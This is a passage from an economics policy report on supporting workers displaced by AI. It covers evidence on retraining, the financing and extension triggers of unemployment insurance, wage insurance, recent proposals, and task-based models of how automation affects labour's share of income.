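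Gains this large and lasting are rare among American training programmes. They came mainly from better-paid jobs, because the effect on the share of people in work faded within a few years. A 15-week information technology course at Per Scholas in New York raised earnings by $28,661 over five years at a net cost of $4,459 per person. Another New York provider, which trained people for environmental clean-up work, hardly raised earnings. Results evidently depend heavily on the choice of industry or the quality of the provider.

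Applicants to these programmes had to pass some mix of reading and maths tests, drug tests and interviews before they could enter the lottery. Most were low-income adults without a degree, and most had no job when they applied. A good course can raise the pay of someone who has been earning $18,000 by a third, but restoring the pay of an insurance underwriter who earned $80,000 before her employer automated the work would be much harder.

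### When job search help moves jobs around

A trial that compares people who got help with people who did not can mislead if both groups are competing for the same vacancies. Crépon and colleagues designed their French experiment to detect this. It covered 235 local employment offices and young, fairly well-educated people who had been out of work for at least six months. The researchers randomly chose what share of each office's eligible job seekers would be offered intensive help from private agencies: none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all. They then randomly chose which job seekers would receive the offer.

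An invented example shows why the offices where nobody got help were essential. Suppose each of two similar towns has 100 job seekers. In the town without a programme, 50 of them find jobs. In the other, half the job seekers get help, and 30 of those 50 find jobs, compared with 22 of the 50 who get none. An ordinary trial held only in the second town would find a gain of 16 percentage points, from 44 to 60 percent. But only 52 people find jobs in the second town, two more than in the first. The people who get help find five more jobs than they would have without the programme, and three of those jobs would otherwise have gone to people who got no help.

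Crépon and his co-authors found little net benefit from job-search help once they counted the losses of people whom the agencies did not help. Those losses occurred in weak labour markets, and Katz and colleagues report no such displacement where unemployment was low. When employers are struggling to recruit, faster job search can fill vacancies that would otherwise have stayed open.

Small trials can therefore overstate what a programme would achieve if it covered everybody, and the error is largest in the conditions a fast wave of displacement would create. The American evaluation of staff help may have this problem because it compared individuals in the same areas, so some of the 7 percent gain could have come at the expense of other job seekers.

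Training tied to an industry ought to be less likely to help trainees at the expense of other job seekers. It gives people skills that employers are short of, and a worker who stops applying for shop jobs leaves more of them for others. Katz and his co-authors make this argument but acknowledge that their trials do not test it. The advantage would also shrink as programmes grew, because training 200,000 people for computer support would eventually fill the vacancies and push down pay there.

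### Training places against the number displaced

From July 2024 to June 2025, 187,108 people took part in WIOA's dislocated worker programme and 37,119 of them received training, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Program Year (PY) 2024 Participants Served Among Core WIOA Programs*. Another 144,462 people received training through the programmes for low-income adults and young people. Most people in the wider system come for help with job search, and only about 5 percent receive any retraining, according to Jacobs and Canedy (2026) in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*

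Levy Yeyati compares the 37,119 dislocated workers in training today with the number of people who would lose jobs in the peak year of his slower path for AI. That peak is 2.6 percent of the workforce, or about 4.5 million people in a US workforce of about 170 million, which is 120 for every dislocated worker now in training. In the peak year of his faster path, 14.9 million people would lose jobs. Most people who lose jobs find new ones without a course, so training doesn't have to reach all of them. The next table shows how the amount of training required changes with the share of displaced workers who need publicly funded training.

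| Share needing funded training | Slower path, people a year at the peak | Multiple of today's 37,119 | Faster path, people a year at the peak | Multiple of today's 37,119 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 220,000 | 6 | 740,000 | 20 |
| 10 percent | 450,000 | 12 | 1.5 million | 40 |
| 25 percent | 1.1 million | 30 | 3.7 million | 100 |

Nobody knows which row is right. Even within the 10 percent row, the required growth in training depends heavily on speed. The slower path peaks after about seven years, so training would have to grow by 43 percent a year until then. The faster path peaks after about two years, so training would have to grow more than sixfold each year. Growth of 43 percent a year would be difficult but conceivable, while sixfold growth looks out of reach for anything that depends on hiring teachers and approving courses.

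At the lower end of this range, finding enough employers to hire the graduates would be harder than finding money or instructors. Jacobs and Canedy report that WIOA spends about $500 million a year on training vouchers for about 200,000 people, or $2,500 each. Project Quest's direct costs were about $10,500 per person. Spending that much on 450,000 people a year would cost about $4.7 billion, less than a fifth of what the United States spends on Pell Grants, its main grants for low-income college students. Training them would take about 11,000 instructors if each taught two five-month courses a year to 20 people at a time. The programmes with the best record depend on firms that will say which skills they need and then hire the graduates, and these firms have a limited number of vacancies.

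Current spending per trainee is small compared with what displaced workers lose. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, a 2005 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, argues that most of the loss comes from lower pay in the next job, and that the budgets of earlier programmes were too small to offset much of it. If training earned a return of 10 percent a year, restoring $10,000 a year of lost pay would take an investment of about $100,000. A $2,500 voucher would restore $250 a year.

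Past programmes have often failed to grow when people needed them. Chinese imports eliminated as many as two million American jobs in the early and mid-2000s, yet Leibenluft notes that fewer than 50,000 workers a year entered training under Trade Adjustment Assistance between 2004 and 2006. Officials approved no applications in the programme's first years, until November 1969. Approvals rose fast once the rules allowed it, reaching nearly 700,000 workers in 1980. Congress cut the allowances the next year, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent to below 15 percent. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

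Funding for the predecessors of the WIOA programmes fell to its lowest level in more than a decade in 2012, when unemployment was still about 8 percent. Some job centres closed, and many areas in the national evaluation ran out of training money. Leibenluft also reports that in the 1980s states had to apply every year for the money to administer trade assistance, which kept them from building a permanent staff. A government that wanted capacity ready for a crisis could make funding rise automatically with layoffs and keep a core of advisers and teachers employed in quiet years.

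### Help that starts before the job ends

In the United States, help for displaced workers usually starts after the layoff. In the national evaluation, a typical trainee enrolled about three months after qualifying for help and finished about five months later. Schmieder and colleagues found that the displaced German men they studied took larger pay cuts the longer they were between jobs. If the gap itself causes part of that loss, the best time to help is in the weeks before a worker leaves.

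Sweden's job security councils help workers who are losing their jobs find new ones. Unions and employers' associations run the councils under collective agreements, and employers fund them with a small percentage of payroll. Workers can see an adviser as soon as they are given notice, which by law is one to six months depending on length of service. The councils offer coaching, contacts with employers and sometimes short courses. Since 2022, experienced workers have also been able to apply for a public grant that replaces up to 80 percent of their pay, below a ceiling, for up to 44 weeks of study. Because employers pay whether or not they are cutting jobs, the advisers are already in place when a large layoff comes.

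The councils report that a large majority of their clients find new work within a year. Those figures have no comparison group, and many clients are skilled workers who would have found jobs anyway. Clients also compete with other job seekers, so the French findings apply here too. The system's advantage is mainly speed, because workers do some of their searching and retraining while they still have a salary.

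Germany's short-time work scheme tries to keep people with their employer. A firm that has lost business cuts hours instead of jobs, and the Federal Employment Agency replaces 60 percent of the lost net pay, or 67 percent for parents. The government has at times also subsidised firms that use the idle hours for training, but relatively few did so during the pandemic. Managers expected normal work to resume soon, and a firm in trouble does not know which skills it will need.

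Short-time work suits a temporary slump better than automation, because hours that an AI system has taken over do not come back. Two other German schemes fit automation better. Since 2024 a qualification allowance has paid the same 60 or 67 percent as short-time work to workers at firms undergoing structural change while they train for a different job with the same employer. The employer pays for the course. If there is no such job, workers who face dismissal can move to a transfer company, which employs them for up to a year while they look for work and retrain. An employer that retrains its own staff also provides a job at the end, which is the hardest part for public programmes to provide. This works only while the firm survives. If a rival that runs almost entirely on AI takes its customers, the jobs its workers were training for disappear too.

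### Measuring who can adapt

Another way to judge capacity is to ask how well at-risk workers could cope on their own. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) built an index of adaptive capacity for 300 occupations, which employ about 92 percent of the US workforce. It combines workers' readily available savings, how well their skills transfer to other jobs, the density of jobs where they live, and the share of workers aged 55 or over.

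Many of the workers whose jobs AI could affect most are fairly well placed to adapt. Of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 23.9 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, such as management and technical professions. About 3.3 million, or 2.5 percent of the workforce covered, have high exposure and low adaptive capacity, and most of them do clerical and administrative support work. If these figures are right, this group is small enough for a government to reach with intensive help.

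The size of the group is uncertain, however. In a January 2026 draft that covered 356 occupations, Manning and Aguirre put it at 6.1 million. The four ingredients also measure different things. Age and transferable skills affect how soon a person finds work and what it pays. Manning and Aguirre cite research finding, for example, that displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 are 16 percentage points less likely to have a new job than those aged 35 to 44. Savings let people pay their bills and search for longer, but there is little evidence that they lead to better-paid jobs. If more job seekers had savings, a long wait for work would cause less hardship, but they would not find work any faster.

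The index also describes how people would fare if they lost their jobs in an otherwise ordinary labour market. A marketing analyst's skills may carry over well to consulting or market research, but that is little help if AI cuts hiring in all three fields at once. Manning and Aguirre partly allow for this by giving more weight to occupations that are officially projected to grow, so the index depends on the accuracy of those projections. It ranks occupations and can't be used to calculate how many displaced workers could find new jobs in a year.

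### Retraining for jobs that AI may reach next

Critics of retraining argue that its record is modest and that courses may prepare people for jobs that AI is about to take over. Jacobs and Canedy provide some of the best evidence for this view. In about 23 million American programme records from 2017 to 2023, they found that 45 percent of participants returned to the same industry and 27 percent to the same occupation. They scored each person from −1 to 1, weighting equally the change in pay and the change in how routine the work was. The median score was 0.01, or almost no change. Since the scores cover only people who found work again, the results for all participants are probably worse.

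The records have no comparison group, so they cannot show what would have happened without the programme. Returning to the same occupation is the quickest way to recover if that occupation is healthy. The score measures exposure to older kinds of automation, so someone who moved from a packing line to an office would count as a success, even though the office job may be more exposed to language models. Apprenticeships had the best results, but they made up only 2 percent of WIOA training in 2023–24.

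*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examines AI exposure directly, and its revised estimates from August 2026 are more encouraging. It compares people who trained through WIOA and its predecessor with similar people who received only job search help. Among workers from highly exposed occupations, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and about $3,000 by 2022–24, mostly because they moved into less exposed occupations. In the 2025 version, workers who trained for AI-intensive jobs gained 29 percent less than other exposed trainees, which suggests that most people do better to train for work that is less exposed to AI.

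A gain of $3,000 a quarter is as large, relative to pay, as the best industry programmes achieve, and it is hard to reconcile with the national randomised evaluation. Some of the gain may arise because caseworkers help decide who enrols and may favour people who would have done well anyway. The 2025 analysis also covered only people with earnings in every quarter studied, before and after the programme, so it does not show whether training helps people find work. It provides little evidence about professionals, because the most common highly exposed occupations among the trainees were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks (Harvard Gazette, 2025).

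The timing of the gains is another reason for caution. In the 2025 version, most of them came from the recent years when employers were shortest of staff. Hyman and his co-authors suggest that a certificate counts for more when firms have to consider people they would normally pass over. But an earlier review of more than 200 programme evaluations pointed to better results in weak labour markets, so the question is open. If Hyman and his co-authors are right, training would help least during a large wave of layoffs, when the most people would want it.

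The less a course raises a worker's earnings, the longer the new job must last to cover the cost of retraining. Suppose retraining costs a worker $10,000 in lost pay, about what Trade Adjustment Assistance trainees gave up, and then raises her earnings by $3,000 a year. She breaks even after three years and four months. If AI takes over the new job after two years, she is $4,000 worse off and has to start again. With a gain of $12,000 a year, the estimate for 2022–24, she breaks even in ten months and is $14,000 better off if she loses the job after two years.

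Short courses look safer when AI is improving quickly, but the gains from Trade Adjustment Assistance lasted only in states with longer courses. Apprenticeships partly avoid this dilemma because apprentices earn a wage while they learn, and an employer that expects to automate a job within two years has little reason to train someone for it.

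## Unemployment insurance and wage insurance under a fast wave

A laid-off bookkeeper needs an income while she takes a five-month course or spends a year looking for work. Unemployment insurance replaces part of her old wage for a limited time. When layoffs come quickly, claimants take longer to find work, and the fund that pays them has less time to refill.

### Who gets paid, how much and for how long

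In the United States, each state runs its own unemployment insurance scheme within federal rules. Workers qualify if they lost a job through no fault of their own, earned enough over roughly the previous year and are looking for work. States typically replace about half of former pay, up to a cap, and most pay for up to 26 weeks. Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12 weeks, while Massachusetts pays for up to 30, according to *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, a brief from the research centre Equitable Growth. Weekly caps vary even more, from $235 in Mississippi to $1,152 in Washington state, according to *UI benefits have not kept up with the rise in unemployment*, from the workers' rights group NELP. In Mississippi, an insurance underwriter who earned $80,000 a year would get at most 15 percent of her former pay.

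Most unemployed Americans receive no unemployment benefits. In July 2026 about 1.87 million people claimed them, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. If unemployment was about 4 percent, as the federal budget assumes for the year, that is little more than a quarter of the unemployed. Some of the others resigned or have used up their weeks of benefits, and many never apply. Unemployment insurance also excludes most of the 16.5 million self-employed and nearly all young people looking for a first job, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*. Reduced hiring of young people is the clearest sign so far that AI may be affecting employment, so unemployment insurance does not cover many of the people AI may already have harmed.

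Germany runs one national scheme. Someone who has paid contributions for at least 12 of the previous 30 months gets 60 percent of former net pay, or 67 percent with children. Benefits last up to a year for workers under 50 and up to two years from the age of 58. After that, people can claim a means-tested minimum income. A 58-year-old may therefore receive unemployment insurance for two years in Germany but 12 weeks in Florida.

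### How the schemes raise money

American employers pay for unemployment benefits through a payroll tax, and states are supposed to save in good years for bad ones. Federal law lets a state tax as little as the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, reports that the median state taxed only the first $14,000 in 2025. States expect to collect $44.6 billion in fiscal year 2026, or about $287 for each of the 155.5 million covered workers. In Germany, employer and worker together pay 2.6 percent of wages up to about €100,000, or €1,300 a year for someone earning €50,000.

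States charge a higher unemployment insurance tax rate to employers whose former staff claim more, so a firm pays for some of its own layoffs. This works badly when the firm keeps few staff, because it pays the tax only on current employees. If a company replaced 900 of its 1,000 staff with software in a state that taxes the first $14,000 of each worker's pay at a top rate of 5.4 percent, it would owe at most $756 a year for each of the 100 people left, or $75,600. At the recent American average of $492 a week for 15.9 weeks, its former staff would draw about $7 million in benefits, which the company would need about 93 years to repay at the top rate.

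### The same million claims over two years and over ten

At those averages, a claim costs about $7,800 and a million claims cost $7.8 billion, however fast they arrive. Speed affects whether the fund can pay them, and probably how long each claim lasts.

In a country with ten million insured workers and an unemployment insurance scheme like the American one, yearly contributions would be about $2.9 billion, ordinary benefits $2.6 billion and reserves $4.8 billion. The table shows the extra cost, and how soon the reserves would run out, if firms automated one million jobs and every displaced worker qualified and claimed. The figures exclude interest.

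| Layoffs | Average claim | Extra benefits per year | Reserve runs out after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 years | 15.9 weeks | $0.8 billion | 9 years |
| Over 2 years | 15.9 weeks | $3.9 billion | 16 months |
| Over 2 years | 26 weeks | $6.4 billion | 9 months |

In the ten-year case, raising contributions by about 2 percent at the start would keep the fund out of debt. In the last case, where crowding makes everyone use all 26 weeks, the fund ends the second year owing $7.5 billion, more than two and a half years of contributions. The comparison still understates how much worse the fast transition is for the fund, because if 8 percent of workers leave these jobs each year anyway, firms spreading the cuts over ten years would lay off only about 600,000 people.

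Contributions fall as claims rise, though only slightly at first. With 250,000 claimants out of work at any time, this fund would lose about $70 million a year in contributions. The lasting loss could be larger, because people who leave the labour force stop contributing and nobody pays contributions on an AI system. On Levy Yeyati's faster path, about 8 percent of the workforce leaves the labour force permanently.

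The pandemic showed how little contributions respond when claims jump. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Outlook* records that regular state benefits rose from $27 billion in fiscal year 2019 to $125 billion in 2020, while state collections rose from $35 billion to $37 billion. States borrowed from the federal government, and their debt reached $54.7 billion in April 2021. Congress also spent more than $650 billion over two fiscal years on temporary programmes that raised weekly payments, made them last longer and covered the self-employed. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards argues that the need for these programmes proves how inadequate the ordinary system was.

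States are less prepared to pay unemployment benefits now than they were at the start of 2020. The U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026* puts their reserves at $75.3 billion at the end of 2025. The recommended minimum reserve would cover one year of benefits at the average cost of the three most expensive years in the past twenty. Eighteen states met it in January 2026, compared with 31 at the start of 2020. California had $20 million in reserve and owed the federal government $21.4 billion, nearly all of the outstanding federal loans to state unemployment funds.

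If every displaced worker claimed the average amount of unemployment insurance, one year of layoffs would cost the United States about $35 billion at the peak of Levy Yeyati's slower path and about $116 billion at the peak of his faster path. The unemployment insurance reserves could cover the slower year but not the faster one. Early saving would be cheap by comparison, since $129 a year per covered worker would add $100 billion to the reserves in five years.

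### Benefits that run out first

Over a third of Americans who start an unemployment insurance claim use up all their weeks of benefits, even with unemployment at around 4 percent. Extended Benefits, a permanent federal programme created in 1970, adds 13 to 20 weeks in states with high unemployment. Equitable Growth describes its role as extremely limited because the rules that trigger it are flawed, and Congress has instead passed temporary extensions nine times.

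The main trigger depends on the insured unemployment rate, the share of covered workers drawing regular benefits. The rate must average at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and be at least a fifth higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. In June 2026 the national rate was 1.2 percent, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026).

Even the two-year wave might never reach that trigger. If 500,000 people a year each claim for 26 weeks, about 250,000 will be on benefits at any time. Adding the 120,000 ordinary claimants brings the total to 3.7 percent of the ten million insured workers. The count excludes people whose benefits have run out, so benefits that are too short keep the rate low.

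States may also adopt a trigger based on total unemployment, although only a minority have done so permanently. It requires the unemployment rate to average at least 6.5 percent over three months and to be at least a tenth higher than in either of the two previous years. If unemployment started at 4 percent, the wave would take at least six months to push it that high, even if nobody found a new job. By then the first people laid off would have used their 26 weeks, and those in a state with a 12-week limit would have been without benefits for three months. If unemployment then stayed high, the extension would eventually lapse because the rate was no longer rising.

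Workers displaced by a wave confined to one occupation would fare worse. If a million office workers across the United States claimed benefits at once, the insured unemployment rate would rise by about 0.6 points, leaving it far below either threshold.

### Longer benefits and the decision to keep looking

Critics of longer unemployment benefits usually object that they delay people's return to work. Valletta (2014), in *Recent Extensions of U.S. Unemployment Benefits*, estimated that ten extra weeks of benefits lengthened the average spell of unemployment by about a week and a half, in both the mild downturn of 2001 and the severe one that followed. But a spell also ends when someone stops looking for work. If benefits only keep people searching who would otherwise have given up, they lengthen measured unemployment without delaying anyone's return to work.

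Congress extended benefits to as much as 99 weeks after the 2008 financial crisis and later withdrew the extensions, which made it possible to separate these effects. In *The Effect of Extended Unemployment Insurance Benefits* (2015), Farber, Rothstein and Valletta used monthly survey records from 2008 to 2014 to follow unemployed people over time. Longer benefits had little or no effect on the rate at which people found jobs, but fewer people left the labour force, both when benefits were growing and when they were shrinking. They estimated that the withdrawal had cut labour-force participation by about 0.1 percentage points by early 2014, or roughly a quarter of a million people.

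An estimate from Valletta's research, which Levy Yeyati uses in his model, implies that another 26 weeks of potential benefits would lower a long-term unemployed person's monthly chance of leaving the labour force from 9.3 to 8.0 percent, if the effect is proportional to the number of weeks added. If nobody found work, about 39 of every hundred long-term unemployed people would then leave within six months, instead of 44. If only a quarter of this effect lasts, as Levy Yeyati assumes, the extension would permanently keep about one person in a hundred in the labour force. Some of the effect may be a change in what people report, because claimants must say they are looking for work.

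Evidence from Missouri is hard to reconcile with the congestion that economists found in France and Austria. In 2011 the state suddenly cut potential benefits by 16 weeks for new claimants. Johnston and Mas (2018), in *Potential Unemployment Insurance Duration and Labor Supply*, compared people who claimed just before the cut with those who claimed just after. Each month of lost benefits shortened the time without work by about a quarter of a month. They found no sign that the faster job seekers had crowded out others, although unemployment was high. Longer benefits may therefore raise unemployment even in a weak labour market.

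An extra month of unemployment benefits does not seem to delay the return to work any more in recessions than in booms. *The Effects of Extended Unemployment Insurance Over the Business Cycle* (Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender, 2012) found this by comparing German workers just either side of the ages at which benefits become longer. Far more people used up their benefits in recessions, so each extra month protected more people. This is a good argument for benefits that lengthen automatically during a wave of displacement and shorten afterwards.

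Benefits may also help workers find better jobs. *Strengthening Social Protection to Pave the Way for Technological Innovation* (Brollo, 2024), an International Monetary Fund study of automation in the United States, found that unemployment insurance helped displaced workers into jobs that suited them better. After North Carolina cut the amount and length of its benefits in 2013, wages and the quality of job matches fell, according to Equitable Growth.

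### When the bill falls on new jobs

*On the Speed of Transition in Central Europe* (Philippe Aghion and Olivier Blanchard, 1994) asked how quickly former communist countries should close inefficient state firms, and showed how the need to fund unemployment benefits could make a fast transition fail. New private firms would hire the workers, but everyone in work, including those firms' employees, paid the taxes that supported the unemployed.

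Unemployment affects hiring in two opposing ways in their model. It holds down wages, because workers who fear a long search accept less, and that encourages new firms to hire. It also raises taxes on each job, since more people draw benefits and fewer people pay for them. If U is the share of the workforce out of work and b is the benefit, the tax per worker is

z = b × U/(1 − U)

New firms create H jobs a year, in proportion to the profit they make on each one:

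H = a × (y − w − z)

Here y is what a worker produces, w is her wage and a measures how strongly firms respond to profit. The wage is

w = b + c × (r + H/U)

where c is how much better off a worker must be in a job than out of one, r is the interest rate and H/U is the rate at which unemployed people find jobs. The next table uses illustrative values (y = 1, b = 0.4, a = 0.2, c = 0.5 and r = 0.1) to show the balance between wages and taxes.

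| Unemployment (percent) | Tax per worker (percent of output) | Wage (percent of output) | New jobs a year (percent of workforce) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 80 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 70 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 60 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 17 | 54 | 5.7 |
| 40 | 27 | 51 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 40 | 48 | 2.5 |

If the government closes old firms at a pace that removes 5 percent of jobs a year, unemployment levels off at just under 10 percent, because new firms create jobs at the same pace. If it removes 7 percent, job creation never catches up. Unemployment passes 20 percent, taxes rise faster than wages fall, and new firms keep cutting back on hiring until the transition breaks down. A slower pace would have moved the same workers into better jobs.

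This reason for caution is separate from congestion in the labour market. The limit on hiring comes from how the government pays for benefits, so changing the tax could relax it. A government facing an AI wave could borrow to pay benefits and spread the cost over decades, or it could tax profits, consumption or the owners of the systems that replaced the workers. AI may also raise output in the firms that lay people off, whereas many state firms closed. The model applies most directly to a country that relies on payroll taxes and cannot borrow.

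The United States passes some of the cost to surviving employers. When a state takes too long to repay money it owes the federal government, the government reduces a tax credit for every employer in that state. The reduction starts at 0.3 percent of the first $7,000 of each worker's pay, or $21, and grows each year. Californian employers paid $126 of federal unemployment tax per worker for 2025, compared with the usual $42. With a further penalty, this could reach $413 for 2026. That is under 1 percent of a $50,000 salary and far below the double-digit taxes in the table, but it falls on firms that hire and is the same amount for a cleaner as for a lawyer.

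### Topping up pay in the next job

Unemployment benefits stop when a person finds work, but the largest part of a displaced worker's loss is often years of lower pay afterwards. Wage insurance replaces some of that lost pay. The American version, part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, was open to people aged 50 or over whose new job paid less than $50,000 a year. It paid half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000.

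A machinist who earned $45,000 and took a job at $35,000 would have received $5,000 a year for two years. The underwriter whose pay fell from $80,000 to $49,000 would have lost $62,000 over two years and reached the $10,000 limit after about eight months. The scheme would need a much higher limit to protect white-collar workers as well as it would have protected the machinist.

Unlike unemployment insurance, which stops when people find work, wage insurance rewards them for taking a job. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) used census records to compare workers covered by Trade Adjustment Assistance who were just old enough to qualify for wage insurance with those slightly too young. Eligible workers were roughly 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. The employment gap later closed, but eligible workers earned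 about $18,000 more in total over four years, mostly because they had spent less time out of work. Hyman, Kovak and Leive calculated that the programme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits.

The result fits what Schmieder and colleagues found in Germany, where men with shorter gaps between jobs took smaller pay cuts. It also concerns older workers, who are the most likely to leave the labour force. However, it comes from a small programme, and people who find jobs faster may be taking them from other jobseekers. If a wave displaced millions of workers at once and employers had few vacancies, the same payments would produce fewer extra jobs, and the programme might no longer cover its cost.

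An earlier Canadian experiment found smaller effects. In the 1990s the Earnings Supplement Project offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75 percent of the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The offer increased full-time work in the first six months by about four percentage points, and most people never received a payment. Workers who expected to return to their old pay saw little value in insurance against a pay cut. Displaced workers may also underestimate how much less they will earn, which is a reason to enrol them automatically.

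### What the 2026 proposals would cost

*A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, a Brookings article by Robert Litan, proposes protection specifically for workers disrupted by AI. Litan has promoted insurance for displaced workers for a quarter of a century. In 2001 he and the economist Lori Kletzer proposed wage insurance on much the same terms as the later trade programme, at a cost of a few billion dollars a year. The cost of any such plan depends above all on how many people lose their jobs. If half of the 4.5 million people displaced in the peak year of Levy Yeyati's slower path each drew $10,000, the plan would cost $22 billion for that year's layoffs. On the faster path it would cost about $75 billion.

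The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends larger and longer unemployment benefits, standard eligibility rules and better data for matching people with jobs. Equitable Growth supports federal minimum standards and automatic triggers, and suggests a jobseeker's allowance, a modest weekly payment for people whom unemployment insurance excludes, such as the self-employed and new graduates. The federal budget projects $40.9 billion in regular benefits for fiscal year 2026, which can be used to estimate roughly what such changes would cost before any AI wave. The sizes in the table are illustrative.

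| Change | Assumption | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly benefits 50 percent higher | Same number of weeks claimed | $20 billion |
| Thirteen more weeks | All 2 million people who run out draw every week | $12 billion |
| Benefits for half of the unemployed | New claimants draw the average amount | $33 billion |
| Jobseeker's allowance | 1 million people, $250 a week for 13 weeks | $3 billion |

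Together these would cost somewhat more than the sum of the rows, since the new claimants would also receive the higher payments. The total would still be a small fraction of what Congress spent in the pandemic. Unless Congress paid, the states would have to find most of the money, and 32 of them do not automatically raise the cap on taxable pay as wages rise. The Niskanen Center's *Back to the base-ics* concludes that such states are less prepared for their most expensive years.

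Anthropic, an AI developer with an interest in the outcome, suggests matching the policy to the level of unemployment. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* summarises Anthropic's proposals as wage insurance while unemployment is still around 5 percent, with automatic, longer benefits becoming necessary at about 10 percent. The 10 percent threshold is late for a fast wave. In the two-year example, unemployment would take at least 14 months to rise from 4 to 10 percent, and the first claimants would have lost their benefits eight months before that.

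*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that trade unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. Unions in Sweden and Denmark have long had close ties to unemployment funds. The plan is partly intended to rebuild union membership, so its appeal depends on a political judgement as well as on how well unions would pay claims.

Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition*, reject most of this agenda. They argue that earlier attempts to cushion transitions did little for workers and raised costs for society, and that such attempts could idle millions. The disappointing record of many training courses supports part of their case, as does the Missouri study on idleness. But the evidence on wage insurance counts against their claim that earlier attempts did little, and the benefit extensions after 2008 kept people in the labour force.

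### Proving that AI took the job

A government could offer better benefits only to people displaced by AI or to everyone who loses a job. In *Resilient by Design*, Ioana Marinescu favours a special scheme, AI Adjustment Insurance, with longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. She also proposes a broader income guarantee in case AI causes lasting mass unemployment. A special scheme concentrates money on people whose old jobs will not return, who may need more help than someone whose factory has closed for a month.

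It is hard to decide who should qualify for benefits reserved for workers displaced by AI. An accountancy firm that loses its clients to an AI-based rival may lay off fifty people without using any AI itself. Another firm may install an AI system and cut staff in the same month because interest rates have risen. A graduate who is never hired has no dismissal for an official to investigate. Employers already have reasons to hide or exaggerate AI's part in layoffs, and if they had to certify the cause, they would also have reason to misstate it to avoid higher taxes or help their former staff.

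Trade Adjustment Assistance tried to base aid on the cause of a person's job loss. Some of its investigators were much more willing to approve applications than others, so people with similar claims could have very different chances of getting help. The cause would be harder to establish for AI job losses, because customs records track imports but no comparable records exist for tasks that software has taken over.

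The Economic Policy Institute raises the eligibility problem and warns that a separate AI programme would need repeated renewal by Congress, which the trade programme failed to get in 2022. A general scheme has offices and staff before any wave begins, and it can pay claims without establishing what caused the job loss. NELP's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) argues that governments need not know the scale and pace of AI displacement before they act.

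General benefits can still give more to people who have lost more. Wage insurance does this by paying according to the fall in a worker's pay, which tax records show, and longer benefits could go to anyone who had held a job for many years. Some of the money would go to people whose losses had nothing to do with AI, which a government with a tight budget might regard as waste. But the American and German studies of mass layoffs found large, lasting losses among workers who had lost long-held jobs for many different reasons, so workers displaced by something other than AI need help just as much.

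## What the direction of technological change decides

Retraining and unemployment insurance help displaced workers only if there are jobs for them afterwards, and the number of those jobs depends on the direction of technological change. Economists who emphasise direction accept that faster automation does more harm, but they argue that long-run wages and labour's share of income depend on the balance between the work that technology eliminates and the work it creates.

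### Tasks lost and tasks gained

The standard model comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Yale. They treat the economy as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which lowers the demand for labour (the displacement effect). It also makes goods cheaper, so customers buy more and firms need more workers for the tasks machines cannot do (the productivity effect). New technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect).

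If an economy spends the same amount on each of 100 tasks and people do 60 of them, workers receive 60 percent of income. The table shows what happens if machines take over ten of those 60 tasks. The output figures are assumptions.

| Case | Tasks done by people | Labour's share of income | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 of 100 | 60 percent | 100 | 100 |
| Small productivity gain | 50 of 100 | 50 percent | 105 | 88 |
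| Large productivity gain | 50 of 100 | 50 percent | 130 | 108 |
| Small gain, then 25 new tasks for people | 75 of 125 | 60 percent | 110 | 110 |

Without new tasks, the average wage rises only if output grows by more than a fifth. The worst case for workers is what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation, which displaces many people but barely raises productivity. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) is more hopeful, estimating that further automation would raise average wages even as labour's share of income fell, though wages could drop in some sectors.

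Over many years, the result depends on two rates. Let machines take over a fraction a of people's tasks each year, and let new tasks for people add a fraction n to the total. Labour's share of income then moves towards

n / (a + n)

If automation runs at 2 percent a year and new tasks arrive at 3 percent a year, labour's share settles at 60 percent. If automation doubles to 4 percent and the flow of new tasks stays the same, the share settles at 43 percent, and output has to be 40 percent higher for wages to be as high as in the first case. With no new tasks, the share falls towards zero.

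### How quickly new work has appeared

New tasks have created many jobs in the past. About 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940, according to research by David Autor and others. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses the same data to measure new titles by decade. Titles added in the 1980s made up 3.8 percent of American labour in 1990, and titles added in the 1990s made up 11.4 percent in 2000. An older count based on different job catalogues shows the share falling over the same period, from 8.2 to 4.4 percent.

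The highest of these figures is about 1.1 percent of the workforce a year. In Levy Yeyati's model, displacement peaks at 2.6 percent a year on the slower path and 8.75 percent on the faster one. Many displaced workers move into existing occupations, so new work need not match displacement one for one, but at these rates it would not have absorbed either peak by itself.

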